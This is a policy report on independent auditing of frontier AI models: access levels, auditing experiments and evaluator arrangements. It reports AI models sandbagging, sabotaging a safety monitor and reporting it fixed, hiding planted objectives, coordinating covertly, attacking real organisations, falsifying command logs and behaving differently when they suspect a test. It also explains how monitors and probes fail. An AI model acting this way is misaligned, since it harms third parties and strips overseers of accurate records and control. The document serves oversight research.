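OpenAI had strong reasons to resist these requests because its opponents could use what they found to win damages. The news publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works. At $150,000 each, damages could in theory reach $1.62 trillion, though any real award would almost certainly be far smaller. An auditor who is not seeking money should meet less resistance. But the prospect of damages also gave the publishers a reason to keep pressing for two years, and an auditor who wants to be hired again may accept less access.

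The publishers' question was also fairly narrow. They could search for text that matched their own articles, while an auditor looking for an unfamiliar kind of misuse may not know which words to search for. Like Google's technical committee, the publishers had no basis for demanding evidence about weapons, and the inspection protocol gave them access to training data but not model weights.

Most importantly, the publishers had a judge who could order OpenAI to produce documents and make its witness testify again under oath. Even so, they first asked for ChatGPT's outputs in May 2024 and did not get a usable sample until January 2026. By their count, the disputes behind their sanctions motion took at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences. An auditor's contract could replace the judge with an arbitrator who must rule within days, and could forbid the auditor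 from certifying anything that depends on logs the developer has deleted or withheld.

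## Proposals for black-box, grey-box and white-box audits, and the experiments that test them

The news publishers suing OpenAI could search its training data but not examine its weights. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit needs access to both the model's internals and information about how the developer built it. Publicly known audits of leading models had until then let outsiders do little more than query the model, and Casper and colleagues worried that this would become the permanent norm.

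Other researchers have since proposed standard levels of access. A few teams have planted faults in models and measured which tools help people or AI agents find them. So far, these experiments provide good evidence for letting auditors train the model and weaker evidence for letting them read its activations.

### Why questioning a model may not be enough

An auditor who can only query a model can prove that a fault exists by triggering it, but can't prove that there are no others. Backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, are especially hard to find this way. If the trigger could be any sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying them all at a million queries a second would take about four years.

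Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced a response. Developers often surround a model with filters, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. A refusal may come from the model or from a filter, and a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the auditor's questions can train the model to answer those well without fixing the underlying fault.

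Access to output probabilities, a form of grey-box access, makes it much easier to measure how likely a rare answer is. Suppose a dangerous answer begins with three pieces of text whose probabilities, each given the text before it, are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. The probability of all three is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. An auditor who can see the probabilities can calculate this from a single run. Without them, the auditor would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that opening at least once (1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 0.95). This method only works for answers whose wording the auditor has already thought of.

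White-box access lets an auditor directly adjust a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, until the model misbehaves. This might expose a backdoor even if the auditor never guesses the trigger. It can also raise a false alarm, since there may be no real request that would produce those activations.

Gradients have already helped people attack models whose weights they didn't have. Casper and colleagues pointed out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading models at the time, were developed on models with public weights. Researchers used gradients to find wording that defeated an open model's safeguards, then tried it on the closed models. An auditor limited to a chat window may therefore be worse equipped than an attacker.

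Casper and colleagues also hope auditors can use activations to show that a fault is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. An auditor could train a simple program to guess from the activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the program can't do better than chance, the model probably isn't using that information. This is better evidence than many unbiased answers, although the program might fail because it is too simple.

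Fine-tuning can bring back abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Finding the right settings for fine-tuning a large model can take weeks or months, but the developer already has them, so outside-the-box access saves auditors a lot of time. Seeing the developer's own test results also helps auditors concentrate on what the developer hasn't tested.

Not everyone agrees that auditors need this much access. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by someone whose company does black-box audits, dismisses the paper as academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. Such access carries less risk than deeper access, works on any kind of system, and lets the auditor observe what the system really does. This last advantage disappears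 if the model behaves differently under test or the developer supplies a different version. The argument still allows deeper access where the stakes are higher, so the disagreement is mostly about how often auditors need it.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, including Casper, grades audits by how confident the auditor can be in the conclusions. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from an audit of one system over a few weeks to an audit of the whole company in which the auditor can rule out serious deception.

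| Level | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Questions to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; output scores; some internal documents | Most of what the company says | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| 2, moderate | Grey-box access to the main systems for months; samples of logs; decision records; staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
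| 3, high | White-box access to all models for years; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, if major investment began soon |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware and records; unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Possibly late 2027, if major investment began soon |

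Brundage and his co-authors call level 1 the peak of current practice. Most outside assessments had relied on public products and information, though a few recent ones had reached level 1. A level 1 auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That finding would be useful, but the auditor couldn't tell whether the company follows its written safety policy or has a more dangerous system it didn't mention.

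At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests to check that the company ran them as described. The auditor also compares the statistical pattern of answers from the audited model with the pattern from the model customers use. These checks should catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but they probably wouldn't catch a company that had hidden a whole model.

To find a hidden model, an auditor at level 3 would check how the company used its computing power. A company with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its records account for only 6.5 million, the other 700,000 might be idle time or a secret training run. The auditor needs records that the company can't quietly alter, and at level 4 also needs evidence that nobody has tampered with the chips.

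Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, mainly because the tools they need aren't ready. Level 3 also faces organisational obstacles, since it requires several accredited auditors to work for years and be paid by somebody other than the company. Corporate monitors would not meet the payment requirement, because the companies they oversee pay them.

Brundage and his co-authors recommend level 1 for every developer that is within about a year of the state of the art, and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. They also want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite standards under which financial auditors qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, if they can't get enough evidence. TD Bank's monitor had to report any refusal that seemed unjustified, but the agreement didn't specify how such a refusal should affect the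 certification.

### What counts as level 1 access

An assurance level combines access with time, staffing and the scope of the audit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes only access, and separates access to the model from information about it and time to use both. The separation is useful because having plenty of one may not help much without the others. An auditor with white-box access for three days, for example, may not have time to build the tools needed to use it.

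Charnock and colleagues' lowest level, AL1, combines black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. They would use it for the largest jumps in ability, or when the decision to release a model depends on the result.

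At the minimal level of information about its own safety tests, the developer could state only whether anything in them contradicts the auditor's findings. At the substantial level, it would share the methods and sample sizes. At the comprehensive level, the auditor would get the full reports and transcripts, and could discover, for example, that the developer had tested a model for hacking only with its filters switched on.

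Charnock and colleagues found that auditors with three weeks or less can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones. They cite the European standard of at least 20 working days, which is longer than outside evaluators have often had. Longer audits cause delay, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so the version it releases may no longer be the one the auditor tested.

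The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, convened a taskforce on secure access with support from Google. The resulting report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), adopts AL1 to AL3 and calls for everyone to use the same terms.

The proposals classify the same kinds of access differently. Hurel and colleagues place a model's raw chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering, at AL2, while Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes raw output scores at its level 1, but the other two proposals put them at AL2. Fine-tuning is white-box access for Casper and colleagues and grey-box for Charnock and colleagues. A contract that promised "level 1 access" or "grey-box access" could therefore lead to a dispute like the one between Barofsky and UBS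 over their engagement letter, which is another reason for the contract to list the permitted experiments.

### Searching for a planted behaviour

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, even where the graders reward the wrong thing, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

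The successful teams' access to the training data may have mattered as much as their access to the weights, or more. Only one team was in the black-box condition, so its failure could also have been bad luck.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale by using an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For example, one copy subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invented citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either examples of concealment alone or a stronger method that also penalised confessions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

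The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target model with each tool.

| What the agent could use | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
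| Ordinary chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper AI | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forced openings to the model's answers, written by a helper AI | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus results from a standard automated audit | Black-box | 30.9% |
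| Chat, plus activations pushed towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without access to the model's internals. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the users it wrote repeatedly said they worked at Anthropic. The agent used this clue to find the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

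White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and then given the weaker concealment training. On these targets, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On targets given the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points.

One of these tools was a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into features that people can often recognise. When the agent investigated a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the features pointed to regulation and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy. It found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. An activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words, raised the count to 14, but two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

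The agent often had the evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fit only the test cases. The autoencoder found features about competitive programming in that model, but the agent then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Pushing activations towards honesty did even more harm, because the models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

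These results count strongly against the assumption that more access automatically makes a better audit, but less strongly against white-box access in general. All five white-box tools read or shifted activations. None fine-tuned the model or used gradients to search for revealing questions, two of the main reasons Casper and colleagues give for wanting the weights. A more capable agent might also have made better use of noisy evidence.

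The successful black-box tools also needed an interface that many users don't have, one that lets an auditor set the opening words of an answer or give the model raw text outside the chat format. A developer could provide this interface without exposing any weights, and on this evidence it would be among the most useful things for an auditor to request.

### Models that hide what they can do

Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A model could hide dangerous hacking skills this way and then use them after release. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

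One team trained five models. Some were sandbaggers, which did badly on certain tests unless the question contained a password, and the others were honest decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing the passwords. In the first phase it could question the models, read their test transcripts and use probes on their activations, and it had 160 person-hours.

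The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed a sandbagger and accused all three honest models. The transcripts misled them because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model's mistakes, while the decoys' odd habits looked suspicious.

The probes did better. A probe multiplies each activation by a number learned from examples of honest and deceptive text, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. One probe correctly indicated deception in a sandbagger across many tests. But probes also raised false alarms on honest models, partly because of the double negatives, and the auditors couldn't tell which alarms to believe.

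In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They trained a model on a correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score jumped. A single example restored the full ability of every sandbagger, and the auditors found the sandbagger they had missed earlier. But training also improved some honest models, so the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

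The final score understates the value of the method, because an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't have to prove that it was hiding anything. The auditor needs the model's score after training, which the method produced reliably. This is the strongest experimental argument for letting auditors fine-tune a model, though Taylor and colleagues caution that passwords may create an unusually fragile kind of sandbagging. The method also needs a correct answer to train on, which could be a problem if the auditor is testing for an ability that no person or other model has.

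Black-box methods can work well on a model that isn't trying to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem fixed. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each of these three models and two harmless ones. A researcher then had two hours to read the results and identified all five correctly.

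The agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its summary. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but this evidence disappeared when the agent averaged over thousands of conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An auditor whose contract provided only the developer's summary of its tests would have missed those two saboteurs.

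Anthropic was testing its own audit, and an outsider might not have done so well. The saboteurs misbehaved mostly on tasks resembling Anthropic's internal work, and two of them misbehaved flagrantly in under 1 per cent of tests based on customers' coding tasks. To write realistic tests, an outside auditor would need to know how the developer's staff use the model, which is outside-the-box information.

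### Keeping the weights safe

The most serious objection to white-box access is that somebody could steal the model. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as high when an auditor can read the model's internals and medium when the auditor can only query it. Queries carry a risk because a competitor can train an imitation on the model's answers. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change the internals as the most dangerous kind of access, since an intruder could insert a backdoor or remove the model's safeguards.

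These ratings are expert judgements, and few of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues list involve auditors. The closest example is from 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta had let the model leave its control, which most of the proposed safeguards are meant to prevent.

One option is a restricted interface through which the auditor sends instructions for an experiment, the developer's computers run it on the model, and the results are sent back. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access if the auditor can run any white-box method but can't copy the weights. Such an interface is difficult to design because harmless-looking results can reveal the weights. If it returned an activation of 2 and its product with a weight, 0.6, the auditor could divide 0.6 by 2 to find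 that the weight is 0.3. Someone could repeat this to steal the rest of the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should be able to object to a particular request and have somebody adjudicate.

The developer could also run the auditor's code. The auditor would get complete access to a mock version of the model and data, use it to write and debug the tests, and then submit them for the developer to run on the real model and data. This protects the weights well, but the developer may see the tests, and the auditor has to trust that the developer ran them on the right model.

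A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose owner can't read what happens inside, could protect both the developer's weights and the auditor's tests. The hardware first produces a signed record of the program it has loaded, so both sides can check that program. The developer then supplies encrypted weights, the auditor supplies encrypted tests, and only the agreed results come out. The non-profit OpenMined has tried software for this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues say such tools are still inefficient for large computations.

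Having auditors work on site is the most practical way to give them full white-box access today. The Microsoft committee's campus office and OpenAI's inspection room are precedents. Casper and colleagues compare on-site auditing to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. Travel adds to the cost, but an auditor on site may work more flexibly and efficiently than one using an interface.

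None of this helps if auditors' passwords still work after an audit ends. Hurel and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, security checks on the auditors' staff, and contracts that require auditors to destroy data afterwards. A developer that already gives hundreds of employees access to its models should be able to manage these ordinary precautions for a small audit team.

### Trade secrets and cost

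An auditor can learn valuable secrets without taking the weights, for example by using a model's output scores to work out part of its design. In a typical language model, the last layer turns a set of *d* activations into a score for every possible next piece of text. If *d* were 2, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two basic lists, even if each list had 100,000 entries. Someone who collected many lists of scores could calculate how many basic lists were needed to produce them all. That number is *d*, which the developer may want to keep from competitors. Real models have thousands of activations in this layer, but the method is the same.

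Limiting how many scores the auditor receives makes this harder. Training methods are more difficult to protect, because an auditor who learns a technique will still know it when auditing a competitor. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers, in which a few people see the secrets and stay out of any work where they could use them. Casper and colleagues make the fair point that AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers, who may take more knowledge with them than an auditor would. They also propose non-disclosure agreements, clear terms of engagement and conflict-of-interest rules like those in financial auditing.

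Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest developers. Brundage and his co-authors estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. The United Auto Workers has paid roughly as much each year for its monitor as a level 3 or 4 audit would cost. A smaller developer might struggle to afford even a level 2 audit, which is one reason to reserve that level for the most advanced companies.

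The developer may be shorter of engineers' time than of money. Somebody has to build the interface, answer questions and supervise visitors, often in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend one dedicated contact person and standard terms, so that the two sides don't renegotiate everything for each model. Google's technical committee spent months on its confidentiality agreements, so standard terms could save more time than any technical improvement.

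### Tools that are not yet reliable

A developer could accept all these safeguards and still object that auditors wouldn't understand what they saw. Casper and colleagues themselves say that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect and that analyzing large models thoroughly is an unsolved problem.

The experiments also suggest that, for now, an auditor shouldn't certify a model as safe on the grounds that its activations seem to indicate honesty. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of the sparse autoencoder and the activation oracle in several stages before the agent could use it. In the sandbagging game, probes gave false alarms.

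But the objection applies only to interpreting activations, which is one use of white-box access. Without doing this, an auditor can fine-tune a model and measure the change, or use gradients to find a question that defeats its safeguards. Both experiments produce behavior that anybody can check. Activations can still be useful as leads if the auditor confirms them by checking the model's behavior. In AuditBench, the features about regulation were only a lead until the agent asked the model about AI policy and read its answers.

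## What access outside evaluators get today, and what the law requires

The sandbagging experiment suggested that auditors should be able to train the models they examine, but public accounts of recent evaluations describe little training by outsiders. Since 2025, evaluators have mainly gained outside-the-box access, including internal reports, transcripts and staff interviews, and they can more often read a model's visible reasoning. Most of this access depends on contracts that the developer can choose not to renew.

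The best-documented access arrangements are those of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests the most advanced models. METR has avoided calling itself an auditor, but it checks developers' claims much as an AI auditor would. It accepts free use of the companies' models but no payment for these assessments.

### From checking reports to seeing the models

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted versions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. Because it had both versions, METR (2025) could tell the public that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately.

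METR has also used unpublished evidence to disagree with Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion".

That winter METR also ran a larger pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make it very hard to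 shut down.

Some of the evidence couldn't have come from questioning a model. The companies told METR enough about their models' designs for it to conclude that none of the most capable ones could reason through a long series of steps without writing them down (METR, 2026). A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled some of the company's monitoring software.

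The companies could not veto the pilot's public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But they could redact their own information, and any of them could leave silently before approving its use, so readers wouldn't know if a fifth company had joined and then left because the findings were embarrassing. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to maintain its relationships with the companies. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

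### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent hacking exercises to do on its own. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how a program would score the exercises.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the three investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total.

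The original plan was for two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a larger set, which included every transcript that mentioned the main message board. The first selection might have been enough to reconstruct the attack, but it could have left out agents that used the board without taking part in the attack.

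The investigators could not run the model behind about 90 per cent of the transcripts in the larger set. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR had argued that independent investigators need to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour, according to The Decoder. Without the model, Wijk and colleagues could read an agent's reasons for joining the attack but couldn't change an instruction and see whether it would still have joined.

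OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July and to seven agreed questions, so the investigators, like Apple's monitor, had plenty of material for a narrow task. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but this was outside the scope. So were the questions of how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's remedies would work.

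OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They wrote that OpenAI's other redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report, but they stood by their conclusions.

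In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of what they did. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST", because the agent had secretly arranged for another command to run. The investigators found only small tests of this technique but couldn't rule out subtler uses. A human employee can delete a text message, as somebody did on Fain's phone, but the agents under investigation could alter the record while the computer was writing it.

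Three people also could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free AI services and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they found considerably less reliable than human researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident, did much of this work.

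### What Anthropic found in its own logs

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

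Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its account. Neither had noticed the intrusion, and without the logs it might have gone undiscovered.

Anthropic and Irregular were the first to review the transcripts, and both had a stake in how the incidents were explained. Irregular is the testing company whose environments had been connected to the internet by mistake. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

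In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with clearer evidence that the internet was real. It usually kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the preceding conversation, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The researchers also found weak evidence in the model's activations that it was sometimes less sure than it claimed. They concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified carrying on.

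This is good evidence that an auditor needs more than logs. The July reviewers had the model's full written reasoning and still took its excuse too seriously. To test the excuse, the researchers had to run the model again, which Wijk and colleagues could not do with OpenAI's main model.

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts in July, and they had missed a set with internet access. Staff discovered the mistake in August while assembling transcripts for METR, so the planned outside review helped expose it before METR had finished reading any of them.

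Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents, made up of seven runs, and no others as serious. If an auditor had instead drawn 20 million transcripts at random, the chance of missing all seven runs would have been (1 − 20/481)^7, or about 74 per cent. An auditor looking for something this rare has to be able to search all the logs.

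Outsiders have seen some of this evidence because Anthropic published a lightly redacted version of the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic also signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on these incidents.

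The UK AI Security Institute found a separate incident itself. It reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access in that case. An evaluator that runs its own tests can keep its own records of them, but it still depends on the developer for records of everything else the model does.

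Anthropic disclosed more cases in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police had complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. The logs existed all that time, but apparently nobody had looked for this kind of behaviour.

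### Employee-like access, with most of the key evidence redacted

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Boero (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), the company can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive information.

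METR guards against leaks by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and allowing only the researchers directly involved to know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by code name (METR, 2026).

METR used the new access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR conducted about fifteen interviews with staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

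Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other developers progress faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of a certificate from TD Bank's monitor might not learn even that much. But METR's readers still have to trust its interpretation of evidence they can't see, and METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

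An earlier METR review, carried out in October under older terms, relied only on Anthropic's internal report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The later team had much better access but could publish much less of what it learned, presumably because it had seen more that a competitor would want.

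Access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report still changed what the public learned. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version described exceeding that factor as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

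On 27 November, a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason was commercial secrecy, so a non-waiver order would not have helped. A second evaluator with the same access could at least have checked METR's reading of the evidence.

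OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Better access would not settle every question. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. A financial auditor can check a company's accounts against accounting rules, but METR has to decide for itself how much acceleration would be dangerous.

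### Apollo and the government institutes

The experience of Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, shows that an evaluator can have access and still learn little. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document describing the model's tests, reports that Apollo received early versions before the release in February 2026. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often said it was probably being tested. It didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

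The UK AI Security Institute found the same problem in a later model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. An evaluator can measure this suspicion by reading the model's reasoning, but only when the model writes the suspicion down.

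The institute has had deeper access for testing safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI described giving it unreleased versions of its safety filters, models with some safeguards removed, and the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. OpenAI could also switch individual protections on and off, so the institute could tell which one had stopped an attack. Anthropic described similar arrangements with the institute and with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. The American centre also tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found an attack that took control of it about half the time. This access is generous, but as the companies described it, it does not include retraining the models.

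### What the European Union can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that no voluntary evaluator has. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to check whether they are obeying the Act. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model when that information is insufficient or when investigating risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. It has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. If a company refuses to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

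For an evaluation, the Commission may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program use another, so the reference to APIs alone could mean black-box access. The rest of the wording is broad enough to cover weights and fine-tuning, but Article 92 does not name either. A developer could argue that API access is enough for the Commission's purpose, much as Google could argue that its committee's right to algorithms excludes weights. The Act leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations and for choosing the experts to separate implementing rules.

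Neither article mentions deployment logs. The Commission could probably demand them as additional information if it could show that it needed them. The articles don't mention legal privilege either, but the EU's courts have recognised a version of it in competition cases. In *AM & S* (1982) and *Akzo Nobel* (2010), they protected communications made for a company's defence between the company and independent lawyers qualified in Europe, but not advice from in-house lawyers. If the same rule applied to AI investigations, the Commission could read a memo from OpenAI's general counsel that an American court would treat as privileged. Showing the memo to the Commission might put that privilege at risk in America, though a company that was compelled to show it would have a good argument that it hadn't waived the privilege.

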